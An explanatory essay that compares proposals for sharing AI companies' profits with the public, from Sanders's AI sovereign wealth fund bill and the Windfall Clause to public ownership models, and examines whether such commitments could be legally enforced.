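*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, says that a 5% annual dividend could provide more than $1,000 for everyone in the country. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,029 each for 340 million people.

The $7 trillion figure is less certain. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic is worth about $1.7 trillion at their late-2026 valuations, and 5% of that is about $250 a person. Most of the fund would have to come from chipmakers such as Nvidia and from the AI divisions of companies such as Google and Microsoft, which have no market price of their own. The estimate also depends on investors valuing the companies just as highly after the government took half the votes and gave some directors goals other than profit. If the companies lost 30% of their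 value, the payment would fall to about $720.

The source of the cash is a bigger problem. According to Roll Call, Sanders said the money would come from the companies' dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are unprofitable. A company has to pay the same dividend on every share of the same class, so private shareholders would normally receive as much as the fund. To provide $350 billion for the public, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion in total. Alphabet, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft together earned a little over $550 billion before tax in their latest full financial years, much of it from businesses the bill would not cover.

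The fund could instead sell shares. Roll Call reported that the bill would ban this, but its text bars only distributions that require a sale. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect regular sales and think they would not weaken the public's influence. The effect on influence would depend on how much the fund sold. If it paid the whole 5% by selling shares, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. The value of the remaining shares might still grow, but the fund could no longer block a majority by itself.

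Congress would also have to pass an appropriation before any money was paid out. The bill authorises it to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus the commission's costs. The money could go to health care, education or housing as well as to cash payments, so a family might receive much less than $1,000 a person in cash. The bill also forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. If share prices collapsed, people who had come to rely on the payments would lose them.

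### The bill's status in December 2026

Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June, and it went to committee the same day, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). As of early December, neither chamber is publicly known to have voted on it. The bill will very probably lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders or another member would then have to reintroduce it. If it became law, companies would probably challenge it as unconstitutional.

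The public is more favourable than Congress. Schena reports that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June wanted the government to require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. Together with Blue Rose's finding on income support, this suggests that people prefer the idea of owning AI companies to that of living on government payments. But the two surveys asked different questions, and few respondents can have considered the details of the levy.

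Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the left. In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the economist Dean Baker says President Trump is showing why it is often a bad idea for the federal government to be directly involved in running private businesses. Sanders himself, when asked about the president's own plans for a public stake, said he had no great confidence that Trump would do the right thing (Common Dreams, 2026). The bill tries to limit the president's influence through the congressional lists and the protection against dismissal, but the president still chooses from the lists.

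### The Sovereign Automation Fund

O'Keefe and colleagues considered a similar idea in 2020, which they called a Sovereign Automation Fund. A government or nonprofit would acquire shares in AI companies, and a large group of people, perhaps everyone in the world, would receive the dividends and cast the votes, which they could not sell. Under the Sanders bill, seven commissioners would cast the votes instead.

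The 2020 report acknowledged several advantages of such a fund. It would give people money and some control over AI, and its assets should gain value as automation spread. Companies would also share their profits from the start, so they might resist less when the sums became very large. A signatory to the Windfall Clause would face its first big payment only after it had become extremely powerful.

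O'Keefe and colleagues still preferred the Clause, mainly because they thought companies would be more likely to accept it than a transfer of shares, which takes value from the owners immediately. They also expected directors to resist a fund that tried to buy a large voting stake. Directors can use a "poison pill", which lets every other shareholder buy new stock cheaply once a buyer's stake passes a set limit, often 10% to 15%. These purchases shrink the buyer's percentage. At Alphabet, the founders' special voting shares would make it impossible to buy a meaningful say.

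The report's other objections concerned price and competition law. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic would now cost about $1.7 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the US government spends in a year. A fund with large stakes in several competing companies might draw antitrust scrutiny. The report accepted that a government could avoid some of these problems by taking the shares without paying for them, but predicted intense political opposition and lawsuits demanding compensation.

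Most of these objections apply to a fund that has to buy its shares or persuade companies to give them up. S. 4825 would pay nothing for the shares and would override any conflicting company rule, including a poison pill. Its ban on coordination addresses competition, but may be hard to enforce when the same commission elects directors at rival companies. The prediction of political and legal opposition has held up better. O'Keefe and colleagues also left room for a combination, with companies signing a Windfall Clause and a body like the Sovereign Automation Fund distributing the money.

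### One company under four arrangements

The table compares what one imaginary company would pay each year under the 2020 windfall schedule, a 5% public stake, a 21% profit tax and a 50% public stake. Each column applies one arrangement alone, and the figures for the two stakes assume that the company pays out all its profit as dividends. Gross world product is $117 trillion, as before.

| Annual profit before tax | Windfall Clause | 5% stake | 21% tax | 50% stake |
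|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $5 billion | $21 billion | $50 billion |
| $1 trillion | $8.8 billion | $50 billion | $210 billion | $500 billion |
| $5 trillion | $777 billion | $250 billion | $1.05 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

At a profit of $1 trillion, more than any company has ever earned, the Clause would collect less than a fifth of what a 5% stake would. It would collect more than the 5% stake only once profit passed about 1.27% of gross world product, or $1.49 trillion, and more than the 21% tax only once profit passed about 11%, or $12.9 trillion. It would never collect as much as the 50% stake. A larger world economy would slightly reduce the Clause's payments. If gross world product were $124 trillion, a company with a $5 trillion profit would owe $763 billion.

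The stakes would operate alongside a profit tax. A company that earned $1 trillion would first pay $210 billion in tax, and a public fund with a 50% stake would receive half of the remaining $790 billion, bringing the public's total to $605 billion. With a 5% stake, the total would be about $250 billion, most of it from the tax.

The assumption about dividends favours the two stakes, because young technology companies usually reinvest their profits. The tax and the Clause would require payment whether or not shareholders received anything. However, the fund would own a share of whatever the company built with the reinvested money.

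The recipients also differ. Dividing the Clause's $777 billion equally among everyone alive would give each person about $95, while each American would receive more than $7,000 if the government divided the proceeds of a 50% stake among its citizens. The smaller sum would matter a great deal to the world's poorest people, who would get nothing from the American fund.

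## The case for public ownership and democratic control of AI

Some people on the left think even a large public stake would not solve the main problem. By the time a company has profits to share, it has already decided which systems to build, where to invest and whose work to automate. They want the public, or the workers affected, to make those decisions. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, calls the dispute "a fight about power, not progress". Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, rejects the idea that the industry's present course is inevitable.

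### Why a share of the profits is not enough for them

Suppose a software company can sell hospitals one of two products. The first replaces medical secretaries and would earn the company $10 billion a year. The second helps the secretaries handle more patients and would earn $8 billion. Without profit-sharing, the company builds the first. If it has promised to give away 5% of its profits, it compares $9.5 billion with $7.6 billion and still builds the first. It would do the same if a public fund held half its shares but had no votes. Economists usually see leaving such choices unchanged as a strength of a well-designed profit tax. But people who object to the company's choice can't change it by sharing the profits.

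This objection applies especially to the Windfall Clause, because a signatory may have made most of the important decisions by the time it owes large sums. Critics therefore say that such pledges leave the economic order unchanged and redistribute only a share of the proceeds.

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, makes a similar complaint about his fellow socialists. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, he says they reflexively want to regulate platforms, tax windfalls and nationalise leading firms, and asks whether socialism can offer more than "a fairer share of what capital has already made".

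Morozov cites the historian David Noble, who studied how American factories automated their machine tools after the Second World War. In one method, a skilled machinist made a part by hand while the machine recorded the movements and later repeated them. In the other, programmers in an office wrote the instructions. Noble argued that companies chose the second largely because it moved knowledge from the shop floor to management, even at some loss of efficiency. If he was right, owners influence which technologies get developed, and taxing their profits later cannot create the ones they passed over.

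Changing who owns AI may not be enough either. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that workers can bargain for better pay because they know things their employers need, and that employers want AI as a cheaper source of that knowledge. A public hospital with a tight budget might still replace its secretaries with AI software.

Signing a Windfall Clause would not stop a government from regulating the company, or a union from bargaining over new software. The objection is therefore much stronger against pledges that replace public control than against those that accompany it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz fear that pledges will replace it. They expect voluntary deals to produce non-voting stakes or rights to revenue, which this administration or the next could cancel without consulting the public.

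### Living on the profits of companies that need restraint

A different worry about dividend funds is that people who live partly on AI profits will resist rules that reduce those profits. By Senator Sanders's figures, a family of four would receive about $4,000 a year. If a safety rule cut AI companies' profits by a fifth and the dividend fell in proportion, the family would lose $800 a year, a direct loss it would not face without the fund.

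Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that governments would have the same incentive. (Nathan Sanders is a data scientist, not the senator.) If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the fund's holding would double, so they expect its managers to support chip sales as keenly as private investors do. Like the critics of OpenAI's offer, they suspect that AI billionaires expect favourable policies in return for a public stake. Their main example is Norway, where they say dependence on oil companies has inhibited climate policy.

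Norway's wealth fund invests only abroad, but the state also earns oil income from a 78% tax on profits, direct stakes in oil fields and shares in the oil company Equinor. A government can therefore come to depend on tax revenue as well as on shares, and the energy tax that Nathan Sanders and Schneier prefer would give it a reason to welcome more data centres. But a government that depends on an industry can still restrain it, as Norway has done by taxing carbon emissions from its offshore oil industry since 1991.

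A broader fund would reduce the problem but not remove it. Dustin Guastella reports in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI stocks make up about a third of the American stock market. If a fund owned the whole market, a 20% fall in AI profits would cut its dividend by roughly 7%, compared with 20% for a fund that owned only AI stocks. Because AI stocks are so much of the market, many people with retirement savings already have an interest in AI profits, and a dividend would extend that interest to people who own no shares.

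Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* suggests, as a partial remedy, that any public stake come with a rule denying the company immunity from competition law, waivers of liability, preference in government purchasing and protection from safety regulation. Legislators could still weaken the rule if voters wanted higher dividends.

### A state-owned developer

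Those who want public control disagree about what the public should own and who should run it.

| Form | Who pays | Who decides | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned developer | Taxpayers, and users if it charges them | A public agency or university | Apertus, a Swiss language model |
| Public computing | Governments and donors | A public body or consortium that allocates computing time | Empire AI in New York |
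| Regulated utility | Private investors, who recover their costs through prices | A commission that sets prices and conditions | Electricity companies |
| Cooperative | Members and lenders | Members, with one vote each | Mondragon, a Spanish group of worker cooperatives that mostly works outside AI |
| Public investment board | Taxpayers, or the whole economy in some plans | Elected members or people chosen by lot | None that directs AI investment |

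*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that the state take over the two companies if they fail in a crash, and divide their work in two. Public laboratories would develop the models under congressional oversight, while local or regional utilities would run the data centres and charge regulated fees. Guastella also thinks a public bailout should mean nationalisation.

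The crash has not happened. Since that plan appeared in August, Anthropic has successfully listed its shares, and buying Anthropic and OpenAI outright would now cost about $3.5 trillion.

A government could instead build its own models and leave private companies alone. Supporters call this a public option, after the proposal for a government health insurer that would compete with private ones. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* says that public models would set a baseline for price, quality and ethics, which companies would have to match to keep their customers.

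In Switzerland, two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the AI model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and published its training code and data. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the programme behind Apertus has 20 million Swiss francs from the federal university system, draws on more than 800 researchers, and plans to distribute 10 to 20 million hours of chip time in 2026. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, that time would be worth $25 million to $50 million. SATW's *Compliant by design* reports that training Apertus occupied more than 4,000 Nvidia chips for several months and used over a million francs' worth of electricity.

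The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than four million downloads and at least 70 known deployments. But a specialist at a company that uses Apertus estimated that the first version launched about two years behind the best American models. A Zurich agency tested Apertus and decided not to use it for clients. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that the aim was not to compete with private frontier models. Apertus may put some pressure on companies that sell translation, but it puts very little on those that sell AI agents for programming.

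### Public computing and regulated utilities

Public computing requires less of the state, which buys the machines and lets others decide what to build on them. Empire AI, a consortium of ten universities and research institutions in New York, has more than $500 million in public and private funding, including up to $340 million from the state, according to CNYBJ, a business journal. Its $40 million Beta machine came fully online in August 2026, with more than 300 research projects waiting to use it. A much larger facility should be ready by the end of 2027 (SUNY, *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online*, 2026).

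Only researchers at the member institutions can use the new machine. It also runs on Nvidia chips, so part of the public money goes to one of the companies whose power critics want to reduce. In *AI Nationalisms* (2024), the AI Now Institute doubted that public investment could achieve its aims in an industry where a few companies hold so much of the capital and talent. California has legislated for a public cloud called CalCompute, but according to California Compute, the scheme will take effect only if the legislature funds it. A report on its costs and governance is due by 1 January 2027.

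Utility regulation would leave AI companies in private hands and limit what they could charge. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares large AI models with electricity infrastructure. American regulators traditionally set an electricity company's prices with this formula:

Allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (allowed return × value of assets)

Suppose an AI company has $10 billion of data centres that last five years, running costs of $2 billion a year and an allowed return of 8%. It could collect $4.8 billion a year, made up of $2 billion for depreciation, $2 billion for running costs and $0.8 billion for the return. Any larger surplus would go to customers as lower prices, so there would be no windfall to donate. The commission could also require the company to serve everyone or meet safety standards. A well-known weakness of the method is that a company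 that adds $1 billion of data centres may earn another $80 million a year even if nobody needs them. The method also suits services that change slowly, whereas a leading AI model can lose most of its commercial value within months.

### Cooperatives, trusts and investment boards

Cooperatives would find it hard to raise enough capital. If a million people each paid $100 to join one, it would have $100 million, less than half of what OpenAI spends in a day. A cooperative could still adapt a free model for its members. In *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires*, Tortorici and Scholz (2026) note that three American corporations own about two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure, and they criticise cooperatives that avoid politics.

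The choice of members also matters, because a cooperative of AI engineers would move control from shareholders to a few thousand highly paid people. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) would base decision-making power on who is affected by AI and how deeply, rather than leave decisions to engineers or elected officials. This principle is fairly easy to apply in a hospital, where secretaries would have a say over software that might replace them, but much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that affects almost everyone. The economist Cecilia Rikap, cited in the same essay, wants international control because people outside the United States also supplied training data.

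Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) prefers purpose trusts, which hold property for a stated goal rather than for named beneficiaries. Several trusts could pursue different goals, so people would not have to agree on a single use for AI. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust that appoints directors, but it has no claim on the company's profits. Before a trust could own a company, somebody would have to donate, buy or expropriate the shares.

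The most ambitious plan would put investment across the whole economy under democratic control. In two essays in New Left Review, the social theorist Aaron Benanav proposes that companies use a separate currency of "points", which they could spend only on production and investment. Democratic Investment Boards would allocate the points by weighing aims such as efficiency, ecological sustainability, care and free time. Councils of workers, consumers, community representatives and experts would coordinate each industry and region. Companies would still compete, but they could not keep their earnings and use them to steer the economy.

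Morozov replies that people cannot settle their values first and then apply them to AI, because using AI changes what they value. Nobody voted on what chatbots should mean for teaching or friendship. He would rather fund many experiments, such as city models trained on public documents, or models that archivists build for endangered languages. In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, he adds that Benanav never explains how his proposed system could win political support. Morozov's own plan also lacks detail, since he gives no budget and does not say who would choose the experiments.

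Citizens chosen by lot could do some of this work without forming a permanent political class. Ireland gathered 99 of them in 2016, and their recommendation to end the constitutional ban on abortion led to a 2018 referendum that repealed it. But they advised on a few defined questions, which is much easier than directing billions of dollars into competing technologies every year.

### Cost, talent and speed

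Empire AI's entire funding would cover OpenAI's costs for a little over two days. Schneier and Sanders point out that Congress already manages about $200 billion of research and development. At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together spend about $154 billion a year and lose $46 billion. If a public agency took them over and customers kept paying, taxpayers would cover only the loss, about a quarter of the federal research portfolio. Taxpayers would have to cover nearly all of the $154 billion if the agency gave the models away as a public good.

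Public developers could also aim for cheaper models. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) notes that Chinese companies give away smaller models that developers can train on older chips and run on personal computers. A public body could adapt these for a fraction of the cost of building one from scratch, but it would rely on the companies to keep releasing them.

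Hiring and keeping researchers may be harder than finding the money. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers in line with the civil service and let dissatisfied staff leave, which is risky while private companies want to hire them. The national laboratories they admire may be a better model. Contractors run nearly all of the US Department of Energy's laboratories and do not have to follow civil service pay scales. Some researchers would also accept less money to work on AI in the public interest. Anthropic's employees have been generous with their shares, but the company had already made many of them rich, so their generosity is limited evidence that researchers would accept lower pay.

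A specialist quoted by Swissinfo observed that "two years is enormous in a sector that advances every three months". Some advocates of public ownership would welcome a slower pace. One Project's *How to Make AI* argues that every chief executive has to move fast because a competitor will if they don't, and Schneier and Sanders would replace rival training runs with scientific cooperation. A slower pace would work only if public developers replaced the private ones, because a slow public option alongside fast private companies would fall further behind.

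### The record of state enterprise

Opponents doubt that governments can run a fast-moving industry. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* treats the current proposals as the latest in a long series of calls for political control of new technology. Japan is a discouraging precedent. In 1982 its government began a ten-year programme to build specialised computers for AI. The programme spent more than ¥50 billion but had little commercial success because ordinary computers improved faster.

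Governments have done better with infrastructure. Ben Tarnoff, a technology worker who wrote *Internet for the People* (2022), wants to take internet networks out of private hands. He told Laczó (2022), in *Why Waste Our Data in Online Malls?*, that policies against monopoly are not enough. Chattanooga, Tennessee, shows that his approach can work. The city's public electricity company built a fibre network, partly with a federal grant of about $111 million, and by 2010 offered some of the fastest home connections in the country. But fibre lasts for decades, while AI chips become outdated in a few years, so Chattanooga is better evidence for public data centres than for a public developer of frontier models.

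The public can also gain control without owning everything. *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), published by Abdul El-Sayed's 2026 Senate campaign in Michigan, proposes that the public appoint or elect a majority of directors at frontier AI companies. Volkswagen has a similar balance of power. Employee representatives hold half the seats on its supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony, which owns a fifth of the votes, holds two more. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) cites the company as a case where public ownership limits how many jobs move abroad. When Volkswagen wanted to close German factories in 2024, its workers prevented immediate closures and compulsory redundancies, but in return accepted more than 35,000 job cuts by 2030.

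## Whether the commitment can be enforced and would last

A company that signed a Windfall Clause today might not owe a large payment for decades. By then it would have different directors and shareholders, and enough money to challenge the contract through every available court. Taxes and public funds, by contrast, can be repealed by a later government.

### Why directors may sign

More large American companies incorporate in Delaware than in any other state, so O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on its law. Delaware companies may give money away if their directors believe the gift benefits the company, and the benefit can be as vague as goodwill. Under the business judgment rule, judges defer to directors who decided honestly, on reasonable information and without a personal stake. Gifts must also be reasonable in size, and Delaware judges use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate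 donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. As of 2020, no American court had struck down a corporate gift in any modern case.

Under the 2020 schedule, a company's payments would exceed that guideline in a very successful year, passing 10% of its profit once the profit reached about 1.9% of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a judge should look at the expected cost on the day of signing, which is small while a windfall is unlikely and far off.

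Proponents of the Windfall Clause compare it to stock options, which give an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. He made more than $5.3 billion before tax when he used them in 2012 and 2013. The options were worth far less when the directors granted them, though in hindsight $5.3 billion was an absurd amount to pay the head of a small start-up.

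This defence weakens as a company's prospects improve, but Anthropic and OpenAI have a second one because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

Shareholders who objected to the Clause would also have limited time to sue, because Delaware law normally allows three years from signing to bring a claim for breach of directors' duties. In 1990 shareholders of Seaboard, an agricultural and shipping company, challenged a ten-year ship charter that it had signed in 1986. The court refused to treat each payment as a new wrong that restarted the three-year period. Most shareholder challenges to the Clause would therefore be too late by the time a windfall arrived.

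### What makes the promise binding

The distributor also needs a promise that a court will enforce against the company itself. Courts normally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The distributor could provide it by agreeing to set up charitable programmes and to publicise the company's generosity.

If the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise, it could rely on promissory estoppel, a doctrine that protects people who reasonably acted on a promise. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, treats promises to donate to a charity as binding even if the charity cannot show that it acted on them. In one of its examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two, and the donor's estate owes the rest.

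Courts in New York and in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, still ask whether somebody acted on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up a distributor, or persuading other companies to sign, would count as acting on it. A contract with consideration avoids the question, so a company that means to be bound has no reason to choose a promise without it.

Even if a judge decided the directors were wrong to sign, the distributor would probably keep its rights. In 2012 a Delaware judge thought shareholders of the energy company El Paso were likely to prove that its sale to Kinder Morgan involved misconduct. But he refused to rewrite the merger agreement, because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to the terms the shareholders wanted. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a court to protect an innocent distributor in the same way.

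### Moving the profits out of reach

A company that could not cancel the contract might try to earn the profits somewhere else. O'Keefe and colleagues propose binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever those profits are earned. This would block the kind of profit shifting that weakens national taxes.

A company might instead pay everything to its shareholders, leaving no money for the distributor to collect when it sued. The dividends would not reduce the amount owed, because a company calculates its profit before it pays them. But Delaware law allows dividends only from a company's surplus, which is what remains after its debts, and the payment due to the distributor would be one of those debts.

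A company that signed could also sell its AI system to one that had not. Suppose the system is worth $3 trillion and the contract takes two-thirds of the profits, leaving shareholders $1 trillion. If the company sells the system for $2.4 trillion, the sale price counts as profit, and shareholders keep only $800 billion. They break even only if the buyer pays the full $3 trillion, and then the distributor receives as much as it would have without the sale. This protection works only if the buyer and seller both know what the system is worth and the money passes through the company that signed. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that there are probably other ways to avoid paying.

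### The reward for finding a loophole

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher who later co-led a safety team at OpenAI, argued in 2020 that a company in this position would have a huge incentive to find those routes. If it earned $11 trillion in a year, he reasoned, it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape that year's obligation alone. The contract's drafters might have had $10 million, a millionth as much, and would have had to anticipate every loophole decades in advance.

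Leike doubted that any court had ever dealt with such an imbalance. When McDonald's sued two British campaigners for libel in 1990, it reportedly spent several million dollars, while they spent about £30,000 over ten years, a ratio of less than a thousand to one. The campaigners lost, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the trial had been unfair.

His figures fit Bostrom's version of the clause, which has a $1 trillion ceiling. Under the 2020 schedule, a company with a profit of $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion. It could rationally spend up to that much on avoiding payment, which would be enough to fund a very long search for loopholes.

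O'Keefe replied that the outcome depends heavily on who sues. Millions of individual beneficiaries would struggle to organise a case, but a single distributor would have as much to gain from winning as the company had to lose. He would make the company pay the distributor's legal fees and would borrow standard terms from loan agreements, such as rules on accounting and where the company may be based. The 2020 report also suggests giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court.

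The distributor would probably be well funded by then, too. A company making $1 trillion in profit would already be paying it $8.8 billion a year, unless profits had risen past that level too fast for the payments to build up. Extra spending on lawyers also helps less and less, because the judge hears the same facts and reads the same contract however much each side spends.

A more recent case supports O'Keefe. In 2022 Elon Musk, then the richest person in the world, tried to abandon his $44 billion purchase of Twitter. The company sued to make him complete it, and he did so at the original price shortly before the trial. But Twitter had a clear contract only a few months old and enough money for excellent lawyers. The Windfall Clause would be decades old and would cover technology that its drafters had never seen.

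### Remedies under English law

*England & Wales & Windfalls* examines how the Clause would work in English courts. John Bridge wrote it while he was a law student, as part of a project he shelved in 2023. English law is most relevant to Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but Bridge thinks other common law countries have similar rules. He saw no serious problem with directors' duties or early dividends. His main worry was that the distributor might win its case and still receive very little.

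The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, which should put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. English courts compensate only for losses that seemed reasonably likely when the parties signed. They can put a value on a lost chance, but award nothing if the chance was "remote speculation". These rules would help a company that disposed of its AI system before the profits arrived, but would do little for one that had already earned a windfall and refused to pay, because the clause's payment schedule would set the amount it owed.

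Suppose a company sells a system that has a 20% chance of producing $500 billion in payments to the distributor. The distributor's lost chance has an expected value of $100 billion. A judge who puts the probability at 0.1% would award $500 million, and one who considers the loss speculative would award nothing. The company would know far more about the system than the distributor could prove.

Two parts of the legal case for the Clause conflict. Directors can safely sign because a windfall is very unlikely. But the less likely a windfall looked at signing, the more easily the company can later argue that the distributor lost nothing of value.

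A court can also order specific performance, which requires the company to do what it promised. English judges have discretion over this remedy and usually refuse it when money would be adequate compensation, as it often is for a promise to pay money. They will not grant it to a distributor that gave nothing in return for the promise, or use it to undo a contract with an innocent third party, such as a buyer who did not know that the sale would defeat the Clause.

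Bridge describes how shareholders might exploit this. A majority shareholder believes that one division has an 80% chance of triggering the Clause, though few others know or agree. The company transfers the division to another firm in exchange for that firm's shares, then gives those shares to its own shareholders. Those shareholders still own much of any future windfall, but the firm that would earn it hasn't signed the Clause. The distributor would have to prove what the division was worth and that both the company and the buyer acted in bad faith.

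He suggests several repairs, though none that he considers foolproof:

- Outside experts could set the damages, which would reduce the risk of a sceptical judge. The company would probably insist on appointing some sceptics, and experts disagree widely about the pace of AI.
- The contract could state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic possibility. A court might strike this out as a penalty if it led to enormous damages.
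- The company could promise shares of a unique class instead of cash. Money cannot easily replace such shares, so a judge would be more willing to order the company to issue them.
- The company could agree to give notice before it transferred technology in exchange for another firm's shares. The distributor could then ask a court to stop the transfer before an innocent buyer was involved.

Bridge also recommends that the contract explain its purpose at length, because English judges tend to read duties of good faith narrowly. He sees a smaller risk in competition law. If many AI companies publicly adopted the Clause, regulators might treat this as coordination between rivals, which could void the contracts and lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. He thinks this is unlikely but advises companies not to advertise that they have signed. A company that followed this advice would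 lose much of the goodwill that was meant to make signing worthwhile.

### When breaking the contract is cheaper

These weaknesses could make it profitable for a company to break its promise deliberately, which economists call efficient breach. Suppose that keeping the promise costs $100 billion. If the company refuses to pay, it spends $5 billion on lawyers and has a 30% chance of losing and paying the $100 billion anyway. The expected cost of refusing is:

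0.30 × $100 billion + $5 billion = $35 billion

The company therefore expects to save $65 billion by breaking the contract. Refusing is cheaper than paying whenever the chance of losing is below 1 − *L*/*D*, where *L* is the cost of lawyers and *D* is the debt. In this example, the company would pay willingly only if its chance of losing were at least 95%. For a debt of $2 trillion and the same legal costs, the figure would be 99.75%.

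| What the company risks by refusing to pay $100 billion | Chance of losing that would deter it |
|---|---|
| $5 billion in legal costs, and the debt if it loses | 95% |
| The same, plus the distributor's own $5 billion in legal costs if it loses | About 90% |
| $5 billion in legal costs and $20 billion in lost business, whatever the verdict, and the debt if it loses | 75% |
| $5 billion in legal costs, and twice the debt if it loses | 47.5% |

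Making the company pay the distributor's lawyers, as O'Keefe proposes, barely changes the result. Doubling the debt works far better, but courts in England and the United States generally refuse to enforce penalties that private parties write into contracts. Legislatures can impose such penalties, and the US tax authority can add 75% to a tax that a company evaded by fraud. In the same example, a 54% chance of losing would then be enough to deter evasion.

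The table leaves out delay. If the case lasted five years and the company earned 10% a year on the unpaid money, the company would gain by refusing to pay even if it were certain to lose the case, unless the court added interest, as courts usually do. The table also treats the debt as a single payment, but a ruling in the first year would probably also decide what the company owed in later years.

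Fear of damaging its reputation might deter a company from refusing to pay more than the courts would. At Anthropic's current market value of about $2.2 trillion, a 3% fall in the share price would cost shareholders about as much as the $65 billion they saved by not paying. But investors might welcome the refusal, since the money would stay in the company. The pressure would then have to come from customers and employees, who might have few alternatives if the company dominated the market.

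### Whether billionaires keep their pledges

The Giving Pledge, founded in 2010 by Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett, is a long-standing example of a promise that nobody can enforce. Billionaires who sign it promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or at death. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan et al., 2025) counted a pledge as kept if the signer's known charitable giving made up at least 50% of the sum of that giving and their remaining wealth.

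Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, Laura and John Arnold were the only living signers who had given away at least half of their wealth. They had given about $4.8 billion and had $2.9 billion left. The other living signers have not broken their promise, since they can still leave the money to charity in their wills. The 22 American signers who had died are a fairer test. Eight or nine of them had given at least half (the study's own counts differ by one), and 13 had not, although some of their estates were still unsettled.

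The method makes people whose wealth grew quickly look less generous. Suppose someone gives away $3 billion of a $10 billion fortune and the remaining $7 billion grows by 283%, the average growth for the 32 original signers who were still billionaires. The share given then falls from 30% to about 10%. The study also relies on public records, which miss anonymous gifts. But it counts money as given once it reaches a donor's own foundation, and about 80% of the original signers' donations went to private foundations.

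Albert Ueltschi, who made his money in aviation training, signed the pledge in 2012, a month before he died. According to Collins and colleagues, his will would have left nothing to charity if there had been no estate tax at the time. He gave about $400 million, after moving about half of his assets into trusts for his heirs. The estate tax seems to have influenced the size of his gift more than the pledge did.

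Signing the Giving Pledge is also a poor guide to how generous the very richest people are. Fortune (2026) cites Forbes estimates that Buffett, a signer, has given away 30% of his wealth, or more than $60 billion, while George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76%. Anthropic's founders have promised 80%, so they would have to be far more generous than most signers. Individuals can also make binding promises. The Founders Pledge, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention, commits technology entrepreneurs to donate part of the proceeds when they sell their shares.

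### What became of Google's 1%

Google's 2004 promise of about 1% of its equity and profits is closer to the Windfall Clause, because Google made it shortly before becoming extremely profitable. The profit portion was not especially generous, since 1% was in line with the national average according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Do No Evil*.

A year later, Sandberg (2005) wrote in *About Google.org* that Google would donate or invest the value of 3 million shares over up to 20 years, as well as 1% of each year's profits. The Associated Press put the initial commitment at nearly $1 billion. Google gave its foundation $90 million and said it did not expect to give it more for the foreseeable future. Google managed most of the rest itself, and an executive later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this arrangement was preferable for Google.

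Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Google kept its whole promise. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Google.org and Google employees gave $6 billion in cash over ten years, while Google reports nearly the same figure for the whole period since 2004. Google's net profits from 2005 to 2024 totaled about $540 billion, and 1% of that is about $5.4 billion. Google therefore seems to have roughly kept the profit half of the promise, if employees' own donations were a small part of the total.

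The answer for the equity half depends on when one values the shares. At their 2005 price, they would add less than $1 billion, and the total would be close to what Google says it gave. By October 2025, two stock splits had turned the 3 million shares into 120 million, worth roughly $30 billion. A foundation that had received the shares in 2005 and kept them would have had five times as much as Google's reported giving. This favours transferring shares early to an independent owner, because the company then cannot choose how to value its own promise.

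### How AI companies have kept other promises

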